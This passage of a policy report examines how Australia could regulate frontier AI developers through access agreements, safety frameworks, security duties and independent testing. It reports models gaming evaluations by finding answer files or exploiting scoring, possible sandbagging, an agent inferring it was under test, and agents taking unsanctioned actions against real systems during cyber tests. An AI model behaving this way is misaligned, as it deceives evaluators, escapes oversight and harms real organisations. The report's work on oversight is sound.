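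1. **Access.** The developer gives the safety institute each new frontier model at least fifteen working days before release, and any more capable model in wide internal use. The clause states whether testers can switch off safeguards and how much computing they get.
2. **Incident notice.** Each side names a contact who can be reached at any hour. The developer calls within 24 hours of finding that one of its models has entered a computer system in the country without permission, even if the model was still in training.
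3. **Sharing.** The institute may pass serious findings to the regulator and to partner institutes. Australia and Britain agreed in May 2026 to share information on capabilities and risks, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), but a developer's confidentiality terms could prevent them from doing so.
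4. **Equal treatment.** If the developer gives another middle power earlier or deeper access, it offers the same here. If its home government forbids this, it says so promptly.
5. **Publication.** The full text is public, and both sides report every year on what they delivered. The developer may ask the institute to remove trade secrets or dangerous details from its findings, but cannot block an unfavourable conclusion.
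6. **Duration and suspension.** The agreement lasts three years, and either side must give six months' notice to leave. It also lists the grounds for suspending access, as Chatham House recommends for agreements between governments.
7. **Enforceability.** The parties put access, incident notice and confidentiality in a separate contract under local law, with a named court or arbitrator. The rest can stay in the memorandum.
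8. **Regulatory independence.** Signing earns no leniency and does not count as compliance with any law. When parliament imposes a stricter duty, that duty replaces the matching clause.

Developers will probably resist the binding contract and access to models with the safeguards off. If a government must compromise in a first agreement, it can accept a shorter testing period, but it should insist on incident notice and the right to share findings, which place very little burden on an honest developer.

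## Requiring safety frameworks, risk controls and security

Three of the six requirements that Australian ministers announced in November 2026 concern a developer's internal practices: security controls, risk management and a published safety framework. Most leading developers already promise something similar, and the EU and three American states have made such promises legal duties, so Australian drafters can borrow from existing texts. They still have to decide how specific the duties should be and how much to rely on foreign authorities to check compliance.

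### From naming a risk to acting on it

A safeguard duty normally leaves the technical details to the developer, which knows its models better than any official does. The law lists what the developer must decide and then holds it to those decisions. The work has six steps:

1. The developer names the serious risks. Under the EU's code of practice it must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation, and look for others.
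2. For each risk, it sets the capability level at which it must act. It should do this before any of its models gets there, because a company with a finished model has a commercial reason to set the level just above it.
3. It states what it will do at that level, such as blocking certain requests, tightening security or postponing a release, and what it will do if those measures fail.
4. It gives particular officers responsibility for each decision, including one with the power to stop a release.
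5. It publishes the document and explains anything it leaves out.
6. It follows the document, keeps records that prove this, and revises it as its models change.

The table applies these steps to cyber attacks. The clauses and their numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Vague clause | Clause a regulator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | "Misuse of our models for cyber attacks" | The model takes full control of a company's network without human help |
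| Capability level | "Advanced cyber capabilities" | One success in 20 attempts on agreed test networks, with US$5,000 of computing per attempt |
| Measures | "Appropriate safeguards" | Filters stop 95 per cent of a fixed set of harmful requests, and agents used by staff can reach only approved websites |
| Responsibility | "Our leadership reviews the risks" | The chief security officer signs each release decision, and the product team cannot overrule a refusal |
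| Publication | "We share information where we can" | Results appear by release day, with a reason for each omission |
| Compliance | "We regularly review our practices" | The developer keeps test logs for five years and reports every departure from the framework |

A regulator can enforce the requirements in the right-hand column by asking for the logs, repeating a few of the attempts and reading the signed decision. Under those in the left-hand column, a developer could claim that its safeguards were appropriate even after its model had broken into a hospital's computer systems.

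The number of attempts matters as much as the number of successes. As in the earlier example of software flaws, a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will usually succeed at least once in 20. But if the framework requires three successes in 20 before the developer must act, the developer will miss the danger about two times in three. A clause that doesn't fix the numbers of attempts and successes lets the developer choose them after seeing the results.

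Real frameworks often fall between the two columns. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines "High" cyber risk partly as a model's ability to automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The definition makes the company's concern clear, but testers could disagree about which targets qualify. A template from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, defines the risk by what a model can do on its own and includes a safety margin because test results are uncertain.

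A company can also set a threshold that is exact but far too lenient. xAI's August 2025 framework allowed the company to release a model if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. None of the laws described below would clearly forbid this, because they let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU's code requires measurable risk levels but lets each company decide which are acceptable.

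The American state laws also penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises less faces less legal risk. Legislators can reduce the incentive to promise less by requiring each framework to set a measurable capability level and a test method for each risk, and by letting the regulator send back a framework that lacks them. Any levels that the regulator sets itself belong in a lower-level instrument, as compute thresholds do.

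### The EU's code

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to protect the models from theft. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. They must still obey the Act if they sell such models in the EU, but they have to show compliance in another way.

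The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires each signatory to have a framework that defines levels of risk, justifies which ones the company will accept, and outlines the safeguards for each level. In the framework, the signatory must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest level reached so far, which would give a regulator useful warning. Before a model goes on the market, the signatory identifies the model's risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign and research group, describes these as go/no-go decisions that cover development and use as well as release.

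The company must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. The company must also review the framework at least once a year, record any failure to follow it, and explain every change in a log. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The EU imposes detailed duties on developers but has been able to enforce them for only four months.

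### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from internal use. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

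The Act covers only catastrophic risks. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyber attack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaped control.

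New York's RAISE Act covers the same ten topics and the same risks as the Californian law. Unlike that law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. It also creates an office that can make further rules, including a rule requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Large developers must register, name three contacts and share the cost of running the scheme. The Paypers reports that a new state-backed research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review frameworks.

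Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must publish a framework from 2028 and pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. The auditor can read unredacted material, but the state gets only a redacted report, even if it asks for more. Illinois could therefore learn that a company had departed from its framework but not see all the details.

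| | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary route to compliance with a binding Act | In force | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Content of framework | Measurable risk levels, acceptance criteria and safeguards | Approach to ten topics | Detailed account of the same topics | As in California |
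| Authority's access | Unredacted framework | Published framework and internal-use summaries | As in California, and more if the office makes rules | As in California, with a redacted audit report |
| Must the developer hold back an unacceptable model? | Yes, by its own criteria | Only if its framework promises this | As in California | As in California |

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three state laws have become a de facto national standard. Federal policy still relies mainly on voluntary measures, and Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, noted in November that the bills for mandatory federal rules had not become law.

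### What published frameworks and SB 53's first year show

In late 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. They generally set no numerical limit on the risk they would accept and did not say what capability would make them pause development. A regulator would need these parts of a framework most. SaferAI chose demanding criteria, so a low score does not mean that a company broke any rule.

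SaferAI also calculated that a company could reach 52 per cent by adopting the best practices already in the twelve documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' documents with the third draft of the EU's code and found relevant statements from at least five companies for most of the measures. This weakens any claim that the code contains measures nobody in the industry takes, but it doesn't show that the companies do what they wrote, because the researchers worked from public documents. Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight companies in November 2025 lists frameworks for only five. The other three were DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, all Chinese developers of open-weight models.

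There is little evidence on whether companies comply with SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* treats the level of detail in frameworks as something California has yet to decide. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that officials would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and their own suspicions because the law gives them no systematic way to check compliance. The state's annual reports, which start in January 2027, will cover incidents and employees' disclosures, but the law does not require them to assess whether companies follow their frameworks.

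In February 2026, an unclear framework led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had broken SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework seemed to require at the "High" cyber level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the protections applied only if the model could also work alone for long periods. An outsider could not settle the dispute from the text. A regulator that had reviewed the framework beforehand could have asked OpenAI what it meant.

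The law may also leave it unclear which document is binding. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for California's SB 53 while keeping its older Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise that appears only in the older policy may not be enforceable under SB 53. An Australian statute should therefore require each developer to designate one document as its legal framework, and should treat any other safety promise the developer publishes as part of that framework unless the developer says otherwise.

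All three states also let a developer publish a change to its framework up to 30 days after making it. Australia could require notice before any change that weakens a safeguard, except in emergencies.

### Accepting foreign compliance at home

A country could avoid writing a full set of rules by declaring that developers who comply with a listed foreign regime also meet the matching duty at home. Some American states already do this with federal rules. In California and New York, a developer can meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal standard that the state has judged equivalent. Illinois extends the option to its whole Act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits.

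These clauses include protections that Australia could copy. The developer must declare which standard it will follow, and if it breaks that standard, it also breaks state law. If the standard no longer meets the conditions, the state must stop recognising it for new compliance. New York also requires the developer to send the state a copy of any incident report at the same time as it reports to federal authorities. Without similar terms, Australia would have to wait for California's attorney general to act against a company that had harmed Australians.

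Recognizing existing frameworks places little burden on companies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* already advises developers to check whether their existing frameworks will satisfy New York. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the EU's code and SB 53, which suggests that one document can serve several governments. A small market that insisted on its own format would risk product delays. Recognition would also save the regulator staff time, which it could spend on testing and incidents.

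The drawback is that a foreign legislature can weaken the rules. New York weakened its law before it took effect. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December only after negotiating changes, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records that she signed the amendments in March 2026. The amended Act has no such ban. Congress could also override the state laws, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed for at least some of them.

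A statute can limit this danger by adopting a foreign text as it stood on a given date. If California later repealed SB 53, the adopted duties would remain in force in Australia, but the fixed text would also miss any improvements. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reports that the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter wanted regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The best arrangement is a fixed text with a power for the regulator to adopt later versions after checking them. Australian regulations normally cannot follow an outside document as it changes unless the parent Act permits this, so the bill would need to address it.

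Foreign regimes also differ more than their summaries suggest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that governments broadly agree but differ over definitions and scope. Schwab and colleagues cite work by Gomez and others showing that California's "catastrophic risk" has no direct counterpart in the EU system. Australia should therefore decide duty by duty which foreign rules to recognise. For frameworks and security, the EU's code is a better basis than California's SB 53 because it requires measurable risk levels and a decision on whether to proceed. Recognising SB 53 alone would mostly give Australia a description of each company's approach.

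If Australia used the EU's code as a basis, it would still have to add several duties. Companies would have to give the Australian regulator the same unredacted framework that the AI Office receives, and provide a contact who must answer the regulator's questions. Developers that follow no recognised regime, including small open-weight laboratories below the American revenue threshold, would have to file a framework directly with the regulator.

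Australia would also need a lower threshold for harm. An agent that enters a Medicare portal is a serious matter for the Australian government, even if it injures far fewer than 50 people. The American definition also excludes lawful activity by the US federal government, and the state laws let companies withhold information to protect US national security. An Australian law that copied those exceptions would put American interests ahead of Australia's.

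### Why controls must start before release

A safeguard that a developer adds on release day cannot prevent harm that occurs before then. Someone who steals the weights a month before release gets the model without its online filters and can remove most of its trained refusals. The developer's staff may also be running thousands of agents with internet access before release. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people in nineteen cases across ten test runs. These cases, and similar ones that two developers reported that month, occurred during tests of the models' capabilities.

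Security duties should begin when training produces a model worth stealing. The EU's code asks each developer to set a security goal specifying the attackers it intends to withstand, such as criminal groups or its own employees. According to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, the code's required measures for unreleased models include keeping a register of every device and place that holds the weights, preventing copying to unmanaged devices, and limiting and inspecting physical access to data centres. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, adds protection against unauthorised network access and insider threats.

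These measures are much easier to check than a promise of "industry-leading security". An inspector can compare the register with the machines in a server room, or ask a tester to try copying a harmless file as large as the model weights to an outside computer. The three state laws only require a developer to describe its practices for protecting unreleased weights, so a company could comply by accurately describing poor security.

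Internal deployment needs a separate set of controls, because the users are the developer's own staff and their agents. A regulator could require the developer to:

- list every frontier model in internal use, with the date and purpose;
- limit which systems each agent can reach, and record what it does;
- get a named officer's approval before agents can alter training code, safeguards or the tools that monitor them;
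- show that staff can stop all the agents quickly, and practise doing so.

The law must also say when these duties begin. The state laws refer to using a model "extensively internally" without defining the phrase. Australia could use a clearer trigger, such as when a model first gets internet access or becomes available to more than 100 employees. The internet access trigger would cover an agent like the one in the Medicare incident even if only a small research team was running it.

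It is less certain whether the EU's rules cover models used only inside a company. The EU's code covers models that signatories are developing or using, but the AI Act mainly applies to models on the EU market. A developer that kept its best model for internal research could argue that the Act did not cover it. Australia could avoid this doubt by attaching duties to the company instead of the product.

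### Checking a company's controls from abroad

Australian inspectors cannot enter a data centre in Texas without permission. The regulator can still demand documents as a condition of selling in Australia, and make a senior executive sign a statement that they are accurate. Requests for particular records will work better than requests for general assurances. For example, the regulator could pick five dates at random and ask which models staff were using, what those models could access, and who had approved that access. To give false answers, the company would have to alter several sets of records consistently.

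Some of this material would help an attacker, and a regulator that stored it would become a target. Illinois has the same problem with its auditors, so it lets developers require them to read sensitive material on the premises and take no copies. Australia could have its officials do the same at a developer's office in Sydney, or send two of them to San Francisco.

Foreign authorities may be able to share what they know. New York's office may pass summaries of internal-use assessments to "other governmental entities", which could include an Australian regulator, though the statute does not say so. California's Act has no equivalent provision for these summaries. An agreement with New York would take little effort to negotiate, but a developer might write less in its summaries if it expected New York to share them abroad.

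Australia can also check developers' monitoring reports against its own records, because government websites and networks log who connects to them. If those logs show that a developer's agent probed a system in March, and the developer's monitoring report for March does not mention it, the regulator has good reason to doubt the monitoring. This check works only when an agent connects to an Australian system and leaves an identifiable trace.

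None of these methods would reliably reveal a model that a company had left off its list. To find one, the regulator would need information from someone inside the company.

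## Getting models independently tested

Foreign developers themselves produce the records that a regulator demands from them. Even accurate records may describe a test that was too easy, or safeguards that a skilled outsider could break in an afternoon. Australian ministers therefore want companies to allow independent evaluation of their models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. It is independent if somebody other than the developer designs it, runs it and decides what to report.

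### An evaluation from request to publication

Suppose an Australian regulator wants to know whether a new model would let an unskilled criminal break into a hospital's computer network. It first has to set a scope for testers by naming the risk, the kind of attacker, the attacker's tools and the result that would count as serious. Without that scope, testers tend to run whatever tests they already have. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also starts with an evaluation's objectives.

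The request must then identify the exact version of the model, because developers keep several versions at once and one from March may be weaker than the one they release in May. The developer should label that version, list how it differs from the one it plans to sell, and confirm after release that the list was complete. The two sides also agree on how the testers will access the model, which safeguards will be off, and how long the testers have.

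Next, the testers build somewhere safe to run the model. For the hospital question, they would set up an imitation hospital network on isolated computers and plant weaknesses in it. Even an experienced institute can get this wrong. In July 2026, agents being tested by the AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations in ten of 122 attempts at one cyber challenge, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. It could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October.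 A new regulator with fewer engineers should expect similar trouble, and a developer can reasonably ask how the testers will contain its model.

The testers' report should give the number of attempts and successes, the computing power used, the state of the safeguards and anything the testers did not have time to try. They send a draft to the developer, which gets perhaps five working days to correct errors and explain what it will fix. If the developer says it has fixed a flaw, the testers check the fix. The report includes the developer's reply, but the developer cannot remove a finding it dislikes. AISI already shares its results with developers so that they can strengthen safeguards before release, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

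The regulator then publishes a summary and withholds details that would help an attacker. The result applies only to the version tested. The British parliamentary committee that proposed a frontier AI regulator wants a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially, according to SCL. The statute should define "materially" so that developers and the regulator don't have to argue over which updates require a new assessment.

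### Levels of access

A tester can learn only what the developer's access allows. The table runs from the shallowest access to the deepest.

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The same service as a customer | What ordinary users can get from the model, and how easily they can get round its safeguards |
| Safeguards removed | A version without filters and with fewer trained refusals | What the model could do for a thief or a successful attacker |
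| Reasoning records | The text a model writes while working towards an answer | Whether it solved the task as intended, and whether it treated the task as a test |
| Internal documents and staff | Test logs, training records and interviews | Whether the developer's own tests support its public claims |
| Embedded evaluator | Lasting access close to an employee's | How staff use models before release, and whether the company follows its safety framework |

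A government can test a model through its public interface without asking anyone, although the developer's terms of use may forbid attacks on its safeguards and the developer may close the tester's account. These tests give weak evidence about capability, because if the model does not write an attack program when asked, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard stopped it. Testing the model without safeguards lets the tester distinguish the two.

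For open-weight models, a tester can get the first three levels by downloading the files. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. A small country can therefore do its most thorough testing on the models that are hardest to regulate in other ways. But it will usually get its results after the model is released, when nobody can recall the copies.

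Records of a model's reasoning help testers understand its score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", OpenAI's name for written reasoning in which a model considers how it will be graded or rewarded. A tester who saw only the final answers would miss this. But the written reasoning may leave out things that influenced the answer, and a developer may give testers only a summary of it.

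The Australian committee wants outside evaluators embedded in leading developers, where they might notice a powerful model that the company had left off its official list. AISI has already gone some way in this direction, with its specialists trying to defeat the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally.

An evaluator working inside an AI company will hesitate to report bad news if the company pays them or can end the placement. A long stay among friendly colleagues has a similar effect. The American nuclear regulator stations its own inspectors at power plants and moves them after at most seven years, and AI evaluators should probably move much sooner. One or two people cannot watch a company of thousands, so evaluators also need the right to choose which teams to visit and a private way to contact the regulator.

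An Australian evaluator in San Francisco would need a visa, the company's consent and perhaps American clearance for defence-related projects. A joint team from several middle powers would cost each country less than sending its own, and would be easier for a developer to host than six separate teams.

### What British testers found in 2026

The AI Security Institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, gives a good idea of what a well-funded state tester can do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which is capture the flag. Testers hide a piece of text in a vulnerable system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time.

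Those tasks measure separate skills, whereas a real attack requires many steps in the right order. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", an imitation company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

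Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI also qualified the model's success, because the test networks had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The results showed that it could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it network access, but not how it would perform against well-defended ones.

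Parts of this were out of date within weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the company simulation and did slightly better than Mythos Preview on the expert tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. About a month after the launch, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the company simulation in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

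The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of progress, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that no model had passed that simulation before. A regulator who had used the April report to reassure power station operators would have had to update them in May.

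The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, open-weight models with roughly the abilities of the first Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. A government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model should therefore assume it has about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

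### What a test cannot rule out

A single verified success proves that a model can do something, but failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing an attack each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, ten of them will all fail about 60 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 5 per cent, a tester needs 59 failures in a row. At 100 million tokens per attempt, one such test of one model would use 5.9 billion tokens and cost US$59,000 if a million tokens cost US$10.

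Even 59 failures would apply only to the tools and token budget used in the test. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected them to keep improving with a larger budget.

Safeguards have the same asymmetry. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, testers made 1.8 million attempts to get harmful behaviour from 22 models. They recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model was vulnerable. A tester who stopped after a few dozen attempts could easily have reported that the safeguards held.

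Tests also become too easy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed almost all the longest tasks in AISI's narrower cyber suite, even with a tight limit on computing, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Once two models score near 100 per cent, the test cannot show which is more dangerous or how much better the next one is. AISI is building harder simulations with active defenders. A regulator that writes a particular test into its rules will soon be requiring developers to take one that provides no useful information.

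A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment. Despite precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and some of its recent research, and inferred who the human operator was. A model with that much information could act more cautiously than it would with a customer, though this test doesn't show that the agent would have done so. A model could also hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI warned in the GPT-6 Astra system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

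Cheating can make a model seem more capable than it is. The model may find the answer file or exploit a mistake in the scoring, and so get credit for a task it didn't do. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read both the scores and the records of what the model did, which may run to thousands of pages.

That reading suffers most when the testing period is short, because computers can run a hundred attempts at once but people still have to investigate odd results and repeat them. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September 2026, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. On 28 September, AISI published a further finding that Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI may have told OpenAI sooner, but customers who had adopted the model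 in the meantime had no way to know.

A regulator should never certify a model as safe based on an evaluation. It can state that testers with a given budget and level of access did not succeed in a certain number of attempts, and set a date after which nobody should rely on that result. Six months would be a generous limit for results about cyber attacks. If testers do succeed, their finding about that version of the model needs no expiry date.

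### How a smaller country can get the work done

Doing all the testing domestically gives a government the most control, but few can afford a team the size of AISI's. AISI has lowered the cost of setting up testing by giving away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. A new institute could start with Inspect and AISI's published tests, though developers can see those tests too, and their models may have been trained on the answers.

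A country can get more from a small team by choosing one subject that nobody else will cover well, and language is an obvious choice. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Testing Exercise Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, government institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They wrote 6,000 new translated prompts, which few institutes could have checked alone, and also used more than 130,000 cyber security prompts and 40 tasks for agents.

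Australia has less to offer in languages, but it could specialise in testing how AI agents behave on public websites. Its institute could build imitations of the Medicare portal and other government services, and measure how often each developer's agents enter them without permission. Other governments would want the results, and Australia could ask for the findings of their biological or chemical tests in return.

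The network behind the language exercise began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network changed its name in late 2025, when Britain became its coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on shared methods, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The network agrees on methods and runs joint exercises, but it does not operate a shared laboratory that tests each new model for its members.

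The Australian committee would nevertheless let developers that train offshore meet its evaluation requirements through the network, Piper Alderman reports. This is sensible because an evaluator from CAISI can visit a laboratory in California far more easily than one from Canberra, and developers would not have to host a separate team for every market. British and American testers showed that joint work is possible when they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release in late 2024.

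Confidentiality is the first obstacle. A developer may have given a partner institute its model on condition that the institute keep the results confidential, and Australia would then learn only that an evaluation took place. Australia should not accept an evaluation on those terms. The developer can solve the problem by agreeing in advance that the partner may send the Australian government the full report.

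National security is harder to deal with, because the developer's consent may not be enough. In September 2026 the White House blocked British access for 17 days, pending American reviews of the models, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The same month, AISI wrote that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. By October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan, the British AI minister, expected this access to continue but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If Australia relied on AISI, it would lose its test results whenever Washington cut off Britain, and if it relied on CAISI, it would depend on officials whose government may want to shield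 the company.

Institutes also use different tests. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standardisation between AISI and CAISI. One institute may test a model with its safeguards on and another with them off, so their results can conflict even when both tests are sound. Britain is trying to narrow these differences. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street. Until governments agree on standards, Australia can list the information it needs from a foreign evaluation (model version, level of access, number of attempts and budget) and accept any method that supplies it.

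The network has no Chinese member, so its members have no partner inside DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. They can test those companies' models once the weights are public, but they cannot expect reports on a training run in Beijing.

Private firms can fill some of the gaps. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for British testing firms, especially those checking models for critical infrastructure, and that the UK's national accreditation body certify the firms that meet them. A smaller country could recognise those certificates or run its own scheme. An Australian law should require both audits and evaluations, and say which firms are approved for each. An auditor of the kind Illinois will require checks whether a company followed its own framework and may never run the model, while an evaluator runs the model but may know nothing about how the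 company makes decisions.

Approved firms must be able to contain dangerous models, which is expensive. AISI needed weeks and help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to improve its own containment. A firm with 20 employees would struggle to do the same, so governments may have to lend private testers a secure facility.

Australia should combine these methods. It could test agents and Australian government systems itself, use partners' results from biological and chemical tests, and hire approved firms when several models need testing at once or a partner loses access. It still needs a few testers skilled enough to do the partner institutes' work themselves, because nobody else in Canberra will notice when a foreign report is weak. The committee recommends more funding for the Australian institute, and the money would help most if it were spent on hiring these testers.

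### Writing the duty to give access

The British committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A developer's lawyers could read that phrase to mean a customer account with a higher usage limit. A binding duty needs more detail:

- The duty begins before release, before wide internal use of a more capable model, and again after a material change.
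- The regulator chooses the testers, who may come from its own institute, a foreign institute or an approved firm. The developer can object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest.
- Testers can demand each level of access in the table above, but the regulator must justify the deeper levels by the risk it is investigating.
- The developer supplies enough computing for the tests, at its own cost, and does not slow the testers' requests. A legal duty of this kind doesn't create the dependence that a gift of free credits would.
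- Testers get a minimum period, perhaps fifteen working days, which restarts if the developer changes the model partway through.
- The developer may not use its terms of service, or a threat to sue, against testers who stay within the agreed scope.
- The developer may not train the model on the regulator's private tests, or keep copies of them.
- The regulator may share the results with named partners and must protect trade secrets. The developer can ask a court to review a publication decision, but its request does not delay an urgent warning.

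The regulator needs a matching obligation to start testing on time. If it misses the start date because its testers are busy, the developer should be able to go ahead, unless early evidence points to a serious risk.

### When a developer refuses

Few developers will refuse testing outright. They are more likely to offer a weaker version, postpone the start or leave out the reasoning records. The regulator should ask for written reasons by a deadline, since some will be good, such as a flaw the company has found in the tester's security.

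If the developer's reasons for refusing access are poor, the regulator can still test the public version, download the model if the weights are open, and read what foreign institutes have published. If the developer withholds the version without safeguards, the law can let the regulator presume that the model is at least as capable as the strongest comparable model any institute has tested. In 2026, the regulator could have presumed that such a model could take over a weakly defended company network, and could have required matching safeguards for Australian customers. The developer could end the presumption at any time by giving access.

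The presumption is useful because it requires little of the regulator and gives the developer a reason to cooperate before the regulator threatens fines. Government agencies can also refuse to buy a model that hasn't been independently tested. For a new model, the regulator needs the power to delay its Australian launch until testing is complete. If the model is already on sale, the regulator's remaining options are to penalise the developer or order the model's suspension.

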